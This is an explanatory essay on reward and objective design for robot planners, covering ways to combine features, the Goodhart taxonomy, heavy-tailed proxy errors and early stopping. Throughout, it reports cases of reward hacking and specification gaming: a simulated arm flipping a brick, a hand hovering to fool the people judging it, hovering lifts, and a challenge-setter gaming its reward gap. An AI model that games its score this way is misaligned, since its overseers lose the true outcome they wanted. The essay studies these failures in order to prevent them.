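One of McClelland's curves, x^1.1 + y^1.1 = 1, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a designer tries weights for x from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.5 gives (0.53, 0.53), but 0.6 gives (0.99, 0.02) and 0.4 gives (0.02, 0.99). Ten of the eleven weights therefore put the result at or near a corner. To get twice as much x as y, the designer would need a weight of about 0.517. Someone who tried only round numbers could conclude that hardly any compromises were available.

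### When a designer can add features up

The economist Gérard Debreu worked out when an additive score can represent a person's preferences. An additive score has the form

u₁(f₁) + u₂(f₂) + … + uₖ(fₖ)

where each u is a curve that converts one feature into points. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so that the trade-off rates are the same everywhere.

The main condition is that trade-offs among some of the features must not depend on the levels of the others. In 1976, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa defined a group of features as *preferentially independent* if a person's ranking of options that differ only in those features stays the same, whatever the fixed levels of the rest. If every group meets this definition, the features are mutually preferentially independent. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* calls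 this one of the most widely used assumptions in decision analysis.

Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) proves, roughly, that if preferences are continuous, at least three features matter and every group of features is preferentially independent, then some additive score ranks all options as the person does. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* shows that independence isn't enough with only two features. An additive score then also requires the Thomsen condition. Under this condition, for example, someone who is indifferent between (1, 2) and (2, 1), and between (2, 3) and (3, 2), must also be indifferent between (1, 3) and (3, 1).

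The coffee cup example violates independence. Suppose one path is 0.8 metres long with 4 centimetres of clearance, and another is 1.2 metres long with 15 centimetres. If the cup tilts by 2 degrees and nothing spills, the person prefers the longer path. If the cup tips to 90 degrees at the start, no coffee is left to spill on the laptop, so extra clearance is worth nothing and the person prefers the shorter path. But at any given tilt, an additive score gives both paths the same points for tilt, so the tilt term cancels when they are compared. The score must therefore rank the two paths the same way at 2 degrees and at 90, whatever the shape of its curves.

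This failure is often harmless, because a planner rarely needs to rank disasters correctly against each other as long as it ranks them all below an acceptable option. The designer can limit the test to options the planner might plausibly choose. The failure would matter more if the person's preferences changed while the cup still held coffee. For instance, someone might want much more clearance when the coffee is close to the rim than when it is well below.

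### Putting the curve inside the feature

A good defence of linear scores is that the designer can build any nonlinearity into the features themselves. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use a linear score for this reason, citing Ng and Russell (2000). They add that a linear score is easy to interpret and that their method for fitting weights to people's preferences works only with linear scores.

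The designer can fix the three-path example by replacing each feature f with min(f, 0.4), which gives no extra credit for values above 0.4. A becomes (0.4, 0), B becomes (0.4, 0.4) and C becomes (0, 0.4), so B scores highest with any positive weights.

The designer now has to know how much is enough. With equal weights, any cap below 0.9 puts B first. But a cap of 0.1 would also give a much worse path at (0.1, 0.1) the same score as B, and the arm might take that path instead.

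A square root makes the change more gradual. Both of B's features become 0.67, while A and C keep their values of 0 and 1, so B wins when w is between about 0.33 and 0.67. The designer has to judge how quickly extra shortness or clearance loses its value, but doesn't need to name a cut-off. With a square root, a small gain in a feature is worth nine times as much when the feature is at 0.01 as when it is at 0.81.

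Separate curves for each feature can't repair the tipped cup, because there the value of clearance depends on tilt. The designer needs a feature that combines the two, such as

effective clearance = clearance if the coffee stays in the cup, and 0 if it spills

With the original weights of −10 per metre and 1 per centimetre, the longer path scores 7 points higher than the shorter one when nothing spills and 4 points lower when the cup tips over, as the person wants. But the program now has to predict spills, and the designer originally used tilt because predicting them was too difficult.

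Robotics researchers already use curved features in linear scores. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use a driving simulator in which one feature penalises closeness to another car:

−exp(−(7 × sideways distance² + 3 × lengthwise distance²))

The penalty is 1 when the cars are in the same place and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Someone had to choose the shape of the curve and fit the numbers 7 and 3 to the proportions of a car.

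Katz and colleagues tested whether a learned feature could capture what such hand-made features miss. They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare pairs of manoeuvres, then trained a small neural network for each driver as one extra feature. The network took in lane position, heading, speed and distance to the other car together, so it could in principle represent trade-offs that depend on one another. The extra feature improved predictions of new choices for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-made features already predicted best.

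The defence is mathematically correct, because the overall score was still a weighted sum. But a designer could make any score linear by treating the whole intended goal as a single feature with a weight of 1. The defence is useful only if the features are easier to design than the goal. Using a neural network also loses some of the readability that made a linear score attractive.

### Other ways to combine features

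Designers can also stop adding the features up. Four common alternatives treat the three paths differently.

| Rule | How it works here | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | maximise shortness, subject to clearance ≥ 0.4 | B |
| Strict priority | maximise shortness, and use clearance only to break ties | A |
| Worst-feature score | minimise max(0.5 × (1 − shortness), 0.5 × (1 − clearance)) | B |
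| Pareto set | show a person every Pareto-efficient path | A, B and C |

A hard constraint suits a requirement that no other advantage can outweigh, such as not hitting the laptop. The result depends heavily on where the designer sets the limit. If the required clearance rises from 0.4 to 0.5, only C is left, so the arm has to take the longest path. A limit on a poor measure can also exclude the best option. In the original coffee example, a maximum tilt of 3 degrees would have ruled out the leaning curve, which was the person's favourite.

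Constraints can also cause a search program to discard routes that would have satisfied them. Many planners save time by keeping only the best partial path to each area. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to find a short route through a narrow passage, with a limit on how much it may cross a high-cost region. A planner of this kind keeps the shortest route into the passage, which has used up almost all of the allowance, and discards longer routes that could have reached the goal within the limit. The paper's own planner avoids this by keeping a set of Pareto-efficient partial paths for each area.

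Strict priority, or lexicographic order, ranks options the way alphabetical order ranks words, using the second feature only to break ties on the first. If both features are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the weighted sum 10 × shortness + clearance reproduces this order exactly, because it ranks options like two-digit numbers.

Razzaq and colleagues prove that no single score of any form can do this when the features vary continuously. The standard argument is short:

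1. For each level of shortness, the score has to put a path with a clearance of 1 above a path with a clearance of 0, which leaves a gap between the two scores.
2. The gaps for different levels of shortness can't overlap, since any gain in shortness outranks any gain in clearance.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of shortness would need a fraction of its own. There are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

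For a finite list of stored paths, a large enough weight on shortness does rank them by length first and use clearance only to break ties. In practice, however, two continuous paths almost never tie in length, so a very slightly shorter path beats one with far more clearance, and clearance has almost no influence.

Razzaq and colleagues therefore treat small differences as ties. With two features, the loss on the first is at most the chosen tolerance, plus any error from the planner. With three or more, the loss on a later feature can be arbitrarily large.

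| Path | First cost | Second cost | Third cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| L | 0.5 | 2 | 100 |

Strict priority selects K because it has the lowest first cost. With the tolerance, both paths pass the first stage. L has the lowest second cost, and K's is more than 1 higher, so the planner discards K and returns L, whose third cost is 100.

The worst-feature score, also known as Chebyshev scalarisation, judges each option only by its largest weighted cost:

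max(w₁c₁, w₂c₂, …, wₖcₖ)

In the example, each cost is the shortfall from 1. With equal weights, B wins because its worst weighted cost is 0.275, compared with 0.5 for A and C. A wins if the weight on shortness is above about 0.65, and C wins if it is below about 0.35, so each of the three paths wins under some choice of weights.

When options are scored by their largest weighted cost, every Pareto-efficient option with positive costs is optimal for some choice of weights. If the designer sets each weight to 1 divided by that option's cost on the feature, all its weighted costs equal 1. Another option could have a lower maximum only by being better on every feature, which Pareto efficiency rules out. Two options can still tie on their largest weighted cost when one is better on the other features, so Wilde and colleagues add a tiny multiple of the sum of all costs to break ties.

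Kalavadia and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a weighted sum can do by this standard. With n features and the same weights, the option it selects has a largest weighted cost at most n times the lowest available, because the sum always lies between the largest weighted cost and n times that cost. The example comes close to the limit of 2, since 0.5 is about 1.8 times 0.275.

Apart from the tie-break, the worst-feature score does not reward improvement on any feature except the worst one, however large the improvement. The weights are also hard to choose. Razzaq and colleagues call the link between weights and the resulting trade-off opaque, and Wilde and colleagues list the choice of weights as an open challenge.

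The worst-feature version can also take much longer to compute. A planner can quickly find the best path for a weighted sum on a map of connected points, but Wilde and colleagues prove that the worst-feature version is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is efficient on every map. For a simulated arm with seven joints in a kitchen, Kalavadia and colleagues' exact search took an average of 1,048 seconds. Their approximate method took 2.7 seconds and came within about 1% of the best score.

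Some formulas lie between the average and the worst feature. One family for two positive features x and y is

((xᵖ + yᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

This is the ordinary average when p is 1, and it approaches the lower of the two values as p falls towards minus infinity. In the example, B wins when p is below about 0.87, which is only a slight departure from plain addition. Scott and Antonsson, in *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design*, also study a family of formulas with an adjustable parameter. They criticise earlier research for asking which Pareto-efficient options a formula can reach without considering how its parameters affect which one it selects. The designer has to choose both the weights and p, which determines how far a surplus on one feature can make up for a shortage on another.

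Showing people the whole Pareto set lets them choose after seeing what is available. This is reasonable for a chip layout or a district map, but a robot can't ask people to choose before every cup of coffee. The set also grows quickly with the number of features. If 100 options have unrelated values on every feature, on average about 5 of them are Pareto-efficient with two features, 14 with three and 28 with four. Razzaq and colleagues' planner for the whole set is slower than their planners for a single path, especially with many features.

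A program that builds a Pareto set by trying different weights in a weighted sum will miss B, though the set may look complete. Even a complete set depends on the chosen features. In the original coffee example, the leaning curve was not Pareto-efficient on the designer's three features, so a planner that showed only Pareto-efficient paths would have hidden the path the person wanted most.

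## Four ways a proxy fails under selection

A score with the wrong features, poor weights or an unsuitable rule for combining them starts to do damage when a program searches through many options and keeps the one that scores highest. In 2017 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant described four ways this kind of selection can make a measure diverge from the goal it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more formally in 2018 and divided some into subtypes.

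In the paper's simplest model, someone sets a threshold and allows only states of the world that score above it. For the robot arm with the coffee, the states are paths, the score is the proxy P, and the intended goal is V.

- *Regressional*: P contains errors, so selecting for a high P also selects for errors that happen to raise it.
- *Extremal*: selection leads to unusual options, where P and V are no longer related in the way the designer observed.
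- *Causal*: something raises P by a route that does not raise V.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own aims exploits P.

### Regressional: a high score is partly luck

Suppose the arm measures clearance with a camera that sometimes reads a little high and sometimes a little low. Among many similar paths, the highest-scoring one will probably have a reading that was too high.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a standard case, where P and V are jointly normal, meaning that P, V and every weighted sum of the two follow a bell curve. After rescaling, P and V each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all paths, and ρ is their correlation.

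1. Write V as ρP + R, where R is the part of V that the score does not account for.
2. The covariance of R with P is ρ − ρ × 1 = 0, so the two are uncorrelated.
3. Jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent, so R averages 0 at every score.
4. Among paths with a score of t, the average of V is therefore ρt.

If the correlation between a path's proxy score and its value to the person is ρ = 0.5, the loss from choosing among 1,000 candidate paths by score can be calculated. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring path has an expected score of 3.24. Its expected value to the person is half of that, 1.62. The most valuable path on the list is also worth about 3.24 on average, so the designer loses about 1.62 by relying on the proxy.

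This is disappointing but not harmful, since a path chosen at random would be worth 0 on average and the winner is worse than that in only about 3% of searches. Searching more also helps, since the winner among 10 candidates would be worth only 0.77 on average. Whenever ρ is positive, the path with the highest score has the highest expected value. These conclusions depend on the bell curves, because the effect of selection varies with how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025).

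Disappointment can still lead to harm if someone relies on the measured value itself. Suppose 1,000 paths all pass exactly 10 centimetres from the laptop, and the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The path that looks widest will show a clearance of about 13.2 centimetres. An engineer who speeds up the arm because there seem to be three centimetres to spare is making a mistake. An easy remedy is to measure the winning path again, since a second, independent measurement would average 10 centimetres.

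In a weighted sum, each feature's error enters the score multiplied by its weight. With the original weights, a 1-centimetre error in clearance changes the score by 1 point, while the same error in length changes it by 0.1. If both measurements are equally accurate, the winner's score is therefore much more likely to have been raised by an error in clearance than by one in length, and a better clearance sensor would help more than a better length sensor. But no sensor is perfect, and Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

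### Extremal: options unlike the examples

Designers usually set weights by looking at a few examples. Suppose the designer of the coffee score has judged only paths that stay between 4 and 20 centimetres from the laptop. In that range, the person really would accept 10 centimetres of extra path for each extra centimetre of clearance. Beyond 20 centimetres the laptop is safe, and more clearance is worth nothing. The arm moves slowly enough that neither of these paths spills any coffee:

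| Path | Length | Clearance | Tilt | Score P | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve over the desk | 1.2 m | 15 cm | 2° | −1 | −1 |
| Swing out past the edge of the desk | 2.6 m | 60 cm | 2° | 30 | −10 |

A large search will find and choose the long swing, even though the score correctly ranks every path the designer looked at. With a regressional error, the winner is still better than average in expectation, but with an extremal error it can be the worst path on the list.

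Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*, where a simple formula fits the observed cases but selection leads away from them. They also describe a *change in regime*, where the relationship changes at some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A robot arm might similarly become unsteady when almost fully stretched, so that extra clearance begins to cause spills. The dinosaur-shaped graph drawings are also extremal cases, because they look nothing like the layouts Huang tested.

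Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a simulated humanoid robot trained on a weighted sum of rewards. For walking on rough ground, Bora used settings from a robot that turns at the hips, and these had no penalty for twisting the waist. Bora's robot twisted its waist to the 45-degree limit and kept it there for every step, as one would expect for a neglected feature from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Bora corrected the score by giving the waist a target angle and rewarding the robot for reaching it. The twisted robot's logged results looked better than the corrected robot's, with an average reward of 27.4 instead of 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases instead of 5.3%. Someone who cared only about falls might therefore prefer the twisted robot, though the evidence comes from a single simulated training run.

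Scores that rely on a learned prediction can also fail under selection. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player for the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that predicted what the game would do next. The player learned to move in a way that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting fireballs, which does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such players usually reach situations far from the network's training data, where its predictions are wrong. A planner that used a learned predictor of spills could fail similarly by finding a motion unlike any in the predictor's data.

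In the coffee example, the designer could fix the score by giving no credit for clearance above 20 centimetres. A designer who does not know where the formula stops working can instead restrict the search to paths similar to ones a person has judged, but the program will then also miss unusual paths that really are better.

### Causal: a higher score by the wrong route

Suppose a study of photographs of 1,000 desks correctly shows that laptops further from the coffee cup have fewer accidents. A robot arm could still make this finding useless by shoving the laptop aside with its elbow before moving the cup. The straight path of 0.8 metres would then have 15 centimetres of clearance and score 3, well above the upright curve's −1, even if the laptop ended up on the floor.

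The photographs show what usually accompanies a large clearance, but the arm produces one in a different way. A causal failure can occur even when the designer understands the original relationship perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind turbines, which slow the wind, so building many of them changes the wind speeds that made the site attractive.

They distinguish three points at which an intervention can break the relationship. Suppose the designer wants no spills, and the arm's sensors record the cup's tilt and the area of any coffee on the desk.

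- *Shared cause*: slow movement reduces both tilt and spills. Once the designer sets the arm to its slowest speed, the remaining differences in tilt may reveal little about which paths spill. The outcome may well be better than before, but selecting further on tilt achieves less.
- *Intermediary*: a spill leaves a puddle, and the camera measures the puddle. If the arm wipes the desk, the measured area falls although the coffee has still left the cup.
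- *Metric manipulation*: the arm blocks the camera, so the reading changes and nothing else does.

Dharna and colleagues describe an example close to the last case, in which a robot hand learned to grasp objects from the judgments of people who watched it on a screen. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

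In a well-known geometric example, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when only a finished stack earned a reward, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. Grasping the brick earned 0.25, compared with 1 for stacking it, and the program counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table.

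In one version, the program measured this height from the wrong point on the brick, its bottom face (Google DeepMind, 2020). That face ends up on top when the brick is upside down, so the arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

That account made it sound as if a greater height earned a greater reward. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming*, a reader asked why the arm had not placed the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised its bottom face even higher. One of the authors replied that the reward was a fixed amount once the face was above 3 centimetres, so flipping the brick was enough.

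The bottom of a brick is normally high only if something has lifted the brick. Flipping the brick raises its bottom without lifting it, so the bottom's height no longer indicates a grasp. Popov and colleagues found this mistake while designing the reward, and their finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to lift a cube to a target height. An earlier reward depended on the cube's height at every time step, and the arm learned to hover partway up and collect reward without finishing the lift. The researchers switched to awarding 500 points per metre of new height, counting only rises above the highest point so far and only while the gripper touches the cube. A 10-centimetre lift then earns 50 points once, and hovering earns nothing more.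 *APEX* (2026) describes a similar fix for a simulated humanoid meant to climb onto a platform. Before the fix, the reward depended on movement towards the goal, and the robot kept backing away from the edge and slowly advancing again.

Hovering is partly treating a means as an end, since the arm really was holding the cube. Bora's humanoid is a closer parallel to the flipped brick. During training, a measure of how high it raised its foot reached 61% to 69% of the target while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half of the robot's weight. The random variation that training adds to make the robot try new movements had tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass. Without that variation, the robot did not lift its foot at all. Bora's remedy was to count height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton.

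Throwing an object also makes it go up. In a test reported in *Scoop-and-Toss* (2025), researchers removed the reward for keeping a four-legged robot's scoop close to the object. The robot managed only one toss, when it hit the object with the edge of the scoop and flung it away. *GOTT* (2026) guards against throwing by rewarding height only while a robot hand is grasping the object, with no extra reward above 5 centimetres.

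### Adversarial: another party with its own aims

Sometimes the person supplying the options benefits when the score fails. A simplified version of Manheim and Garrabrant's model shows how that person can exploit the score without altering it. Suppose a factory buys a list of paths for its robot arm, and its program picks the path with the highest score. The supplier also sells replacement joints, so it profits from paths that wear the joints out. The score doesn't include joint wear. It overrates some paths and underrates others. Each group includes some paths that are gentle on the joints and some that are hard on them.

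When the factory's program chooses from the full list, the path it picks is as likely to be gentle on the joints as hard on them. The supplier then deletes every gentle path that the score overrates. The remaining overrated paths are all hard on the joints, and the program picks one of them. Wear was unrelated to the score until the supplier used the score's errors to choose which paths to delete.

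Paying people to improve a proxy can turn them into adversaries who game it. The *cobra effect* is named after a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a company paid contractors for every crossing they removed from a diagram, the contractors might add unnecessary crossings to their first drafts.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case involving only AI systems, trained with a method called PAIRED. One system sets challenges for two learners, and its reward is the second learner's score minus the first's. A large gap should mean that a challenge is possible but the first learner has not yet mastered it. The second learner's reward also rises with the gap. In a robot-control task, the challenge-setter could change the resistance of a joint. It appeared to tell the learners apart, and made the task harder for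 the first and easier for the second. The gap grew, but the challenges no longer tested the learners fairly. The researchers never fully established how the challenge-setter recognised each learner.

A path planner that examines 50,000 paths may find many flaws in the score, but it is not an adversary, because all it does is maximise P. If the designer repairs the score, the planner will maximise the repaired version. The repair doesn't change the supplier's aim, so the designer can expect the supplier to look for another weakness. The same is true of a mapmaker who picks whichever compactness measure favours a map. Keeping the formula secret may help against such people, but not with a planner, which cannot run without the formula.

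### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law, because Goodhart and Strathern both described a measure that gets worse once people use it as a target. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so the tallest player is usually not the best. But if taller players are still better on average at the top of the range, height is as good a guide there as anywhere else.

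The calculation above supports this objection. Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition requires the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, but the expected value remains ρt at every score. The correlation between P and V does weaken among high scorers. With ρ = 0.5, it is only about 0.23 among the top-scoring tenth of paths, so the score is less useful for choosing among those paths than for finding them. The post mentions this effect but says Garrabrant probably didn't have it in mind.

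Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", because nobody had formally defined the original terms. The critic seems right about the name. The regressional case is still a useful baseline because it shows how much disappointment to expect from an imperfect score alone. If ρ is 0.5 and the winners of many searches are worth less on average than randomly chosen paths, ordinary error cannot explain the result, and the designer should look for another cause.

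According to the same post, the adversarial category is too broad. It suggests separating scores that reach their maximum in the wrong place from scores that create bad incentives along the way. In its example of the second kind, a system had to learn to walk around a room. Leaving the room ended the attempt without a penalty, while staying usually lost points, so the system learned to leave at once. The example involves no second party, only a system maximising its reward, which suggests that the adversarial category can easily include ordinary optimisation. Another question in the post is whether false information, such as executives inflating their company's earnings, needs its own category.

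Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial variant as less clear than the others. In later work, Manheim argued that failures involving several agents are always versions of single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, the other three variants describe how a score fails, while the adversarial one describes who makes it fail. The joint supplier, for example, exploits ordinary errors in the score. This makes the category less tidy, but the designer has good reason to consider both the errors in a score and who might exploit them.

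It also means the variants overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. The post points out that it is hard to prove categories separate or complete when some are defined by statistics and one by agents, although its author now accepts that this is probably the best anyone can do. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* similarly describes the taxonomy as a set of distinctions that does not fully formalise the problem.

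*CriticHack* (2026) shows how the variants can combine. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images of each attempt. Before training, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Training raised these figures by 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points. Before training, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, almost as high as the 0.64 for successes and far above the overall average of 0.32. In tests on a physical arm, training similarly raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5% and the wrong-drawer rate from 8.3% to 24.2%.

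The regressional account explains part of this, because training favoured errors that the reward model was already making. It also explains why success rose. But these errors were not random noise, and opening the wrong drawer could do real damage, so the regressional model is not reassuring here. The causal account suggests a remedy, because the arm was raising its score by moving something other than the requested drawer. The researchers recreated the images with everything except that drawer back in its starting position and scored those instead. After training on these scores, the physical arm opened the wrong drawer in only 10.8% of trials and the correct one in 18.3%.

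### Symptoms and remedies

Since several variants can occur together, a designer may need more than one of these remedies.

| Variant | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winning options are good on average, but not as good as their scores suggest | Measure the most influential features more accurately, and measure the winner again before relying on its score |
| Extremal | The score works for familiar options, but a larger search finds strange ones that score well and are bad | Limit the credit for extreme values, or search only among options similar to ones that people have judged |
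| Causal | A feature improves, but the result that used to come with it does not | Find out how the feature improved, and give credit only when the intended route produced it, such as height while grasping |
| Adversarial | The score gets worse after another party learns how it works, and again after each repair | Change what the other party gains, withhold the formula, or get the options from someone with no stake in the result |

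## What happens to the true goal as optimisation gets stronger

When a score's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the intended goal, a larger search finds better options on average, even if the score is a poor measure of the goal. With other kinds of error, progress towards the goal may stop while the score keeps rising, or it may reverse until the chosen option is no better than a random one. Which of these happens depends largely on how common very large errors are.

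### Rare but very large errors

The score is P = V + X, where V is the intended goal and X is the error. A path can score very high because it is very good or its error is very large. Which is more likely depends on the *tails* of V and X, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A power law, where the chance might shrink like 1/x³, is heavy-tailed, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

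Suppose the goal V follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. The error could follow a bell curve, or it could follow a power law in which it is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. In both cases, the score has a correlation of 0.76 with the goal.

| Score P | Average V with bell-curve errors | Average V with power-law errors |
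|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 0.2 |

A designer who checked only paths that score about 4 would find both scores equally good. At a score of 10, however, the paths are superb if errors follow the bell curve but only slightly better than average if they follow the power law. Under the bell curve, a high score is far more likely to come from a fairly good path with a fairly large error than from an ordinary path with an enormous error. Under the power law, the ordinary path with an enormous error is the more likely source. High scores are also much more common under the power law, where about one path in 940 scores above 10, compared with one in 15 billion under the bell curve. A search through a few thousand paths will therefore usually reach the range where the power-law score is nearly worthless.

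Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value among options scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit.

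El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful. Both can occur when the goal's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error in the score follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau. This is because an exponential error that exceeds a given level does so by the same average amount whatever the level, so beyond a certain score, a higher score gives no more information about the goal.

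With a power-law error, the true goal rises as optimisation gets stronger, then drops sharply back to where it began. The larger the error needed to reach a threshold, the further the error tends to exceed what was needed. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score, so if it gets there, it tends to land further above it. Among the top scorers, the worse options therefore have the higher scores. When the goal has the heavier tail, the score instead becomes more reliable at the top. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this the benign case.

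El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit when errors may be heavy-tailed, that a designer keep at least the top-scoring share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the designer would keep at least about the top half, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, it would have stopped at the top 1 in 256, but harm began only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

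They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program shows. The proxy used too low a rate of change for the user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting was worth 56,539 to the user, but the one with the highest proxy score was worth 986, less than 2% as much.

### Bounded scores and dependent errors

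Many geometric features have a natural ceiling. A Polsby-Popper score can't exceed 1, and no path on a desk has a clearance of a kilometre. A bounded score can't be raised without limit by a freak measurement, and Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for this reason where they don't distort the goal. (They would distort it for a program that trades shares, because rare, huge gains and losses really matter there.)

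However, capping the score doesn't limit how badly a path can do on the true goal. The error is P − V, so a path with an ordinary score has a huge error if it destroys something valuable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the danger may then depend less on the proxy than on whether the goal has more extreme disasters than extreme successes. They call this speculative because such errors are not independent of the goal, and most of their theorems assume independence.

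If the error depends on the true goal V, even light-tailed errors can stop a search from improving V. Kwa and colleagues give an example where V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the score has no error for other options. The errors average zero at every value of V. But a score of 10 requires either an option ten standard deviations above the mean or a mediocre one, with V near 1 and an error of about 4.5 standard deviations, which is far more common. As the threshold rises, the average V approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the mediocre options with V closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold, so they come to make up almost all of those selected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has a heavier tail for worse options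 and V falls without limit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can write down the goals of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error. They conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default and that developers can't find the breaking point in advance, so optimisation needs a limit fixed on principle. Their claim that the tail can't be measured is convincing, but an unknown tail isn't necessarily a heavy one, and the theorems they rely on cover only a few families of distributions. Someone who can check outcomes along the way also doesn't need to know the breaking point beforehand.

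### Why the optimiser turns at a face

The analysis of tails applies to a search that picks from a pool of options. Many optimisers instead improve one policy in small steps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why this can help the true goal at first and harm it later.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, such as a cube or a pyramid. The corners are policies that never act at random. At a face, some frequency has reached zero and can't fall further. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's measures their disagreement, from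 0 degrees, where they rank all policies alike, to 180 degrees, where they rank them in reverse.

The triangle from the discussion of weights is a two-dimensional polytope. Neither a nor b can fall below 0, and their sum can't exceed 1. The goal is 0.4a + 0.6b, the proxy is 0.6a + 0.4b, and the angle between them is about 23 degrees. Suppose the optimiser starts at (0.2, 0.2) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

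| Stage | Point (a, b) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reaches the edge | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reaches the corner | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Inside the triangle, the optimiser moves straight in the proxy's direction. The goal rises too, as it does whenever the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is below 90 degrees. At the edge, the optimiser can't continue straight, so it follows the edge towards the corner, which raises the proxy a little more but lowers the goal.

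A turn can also raise the goal, as sliding to the same corner would if the goal were 0.55a + 0.45b. But a polytope with many faces forces many turns, and each one can point the optimiser away from the goal. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks as the optimiser moves, so its path bends further from the proxy's direction. This makes a fall in the goal more likely late in the process and when the angle between proxy and goal is large.

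Researchers tested how often stronger optimisation of a proxy first helps and then harms the true goal. They generated small grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the goal, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, over 30,400 data points. That figure counts falls of any size, and no designer chose the proxies, so it is poor evidence of how often a carefully made score would fail. It shows that the effect can occur without any special trick or loophole.

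### Stopping early

The geometry also suggests when to stop. The designer picks θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true goal. The optimiser stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain per unit from moving straight in the proxy's direction. Past that point, further optimisation would lower at least one goal within θ of the proxy.

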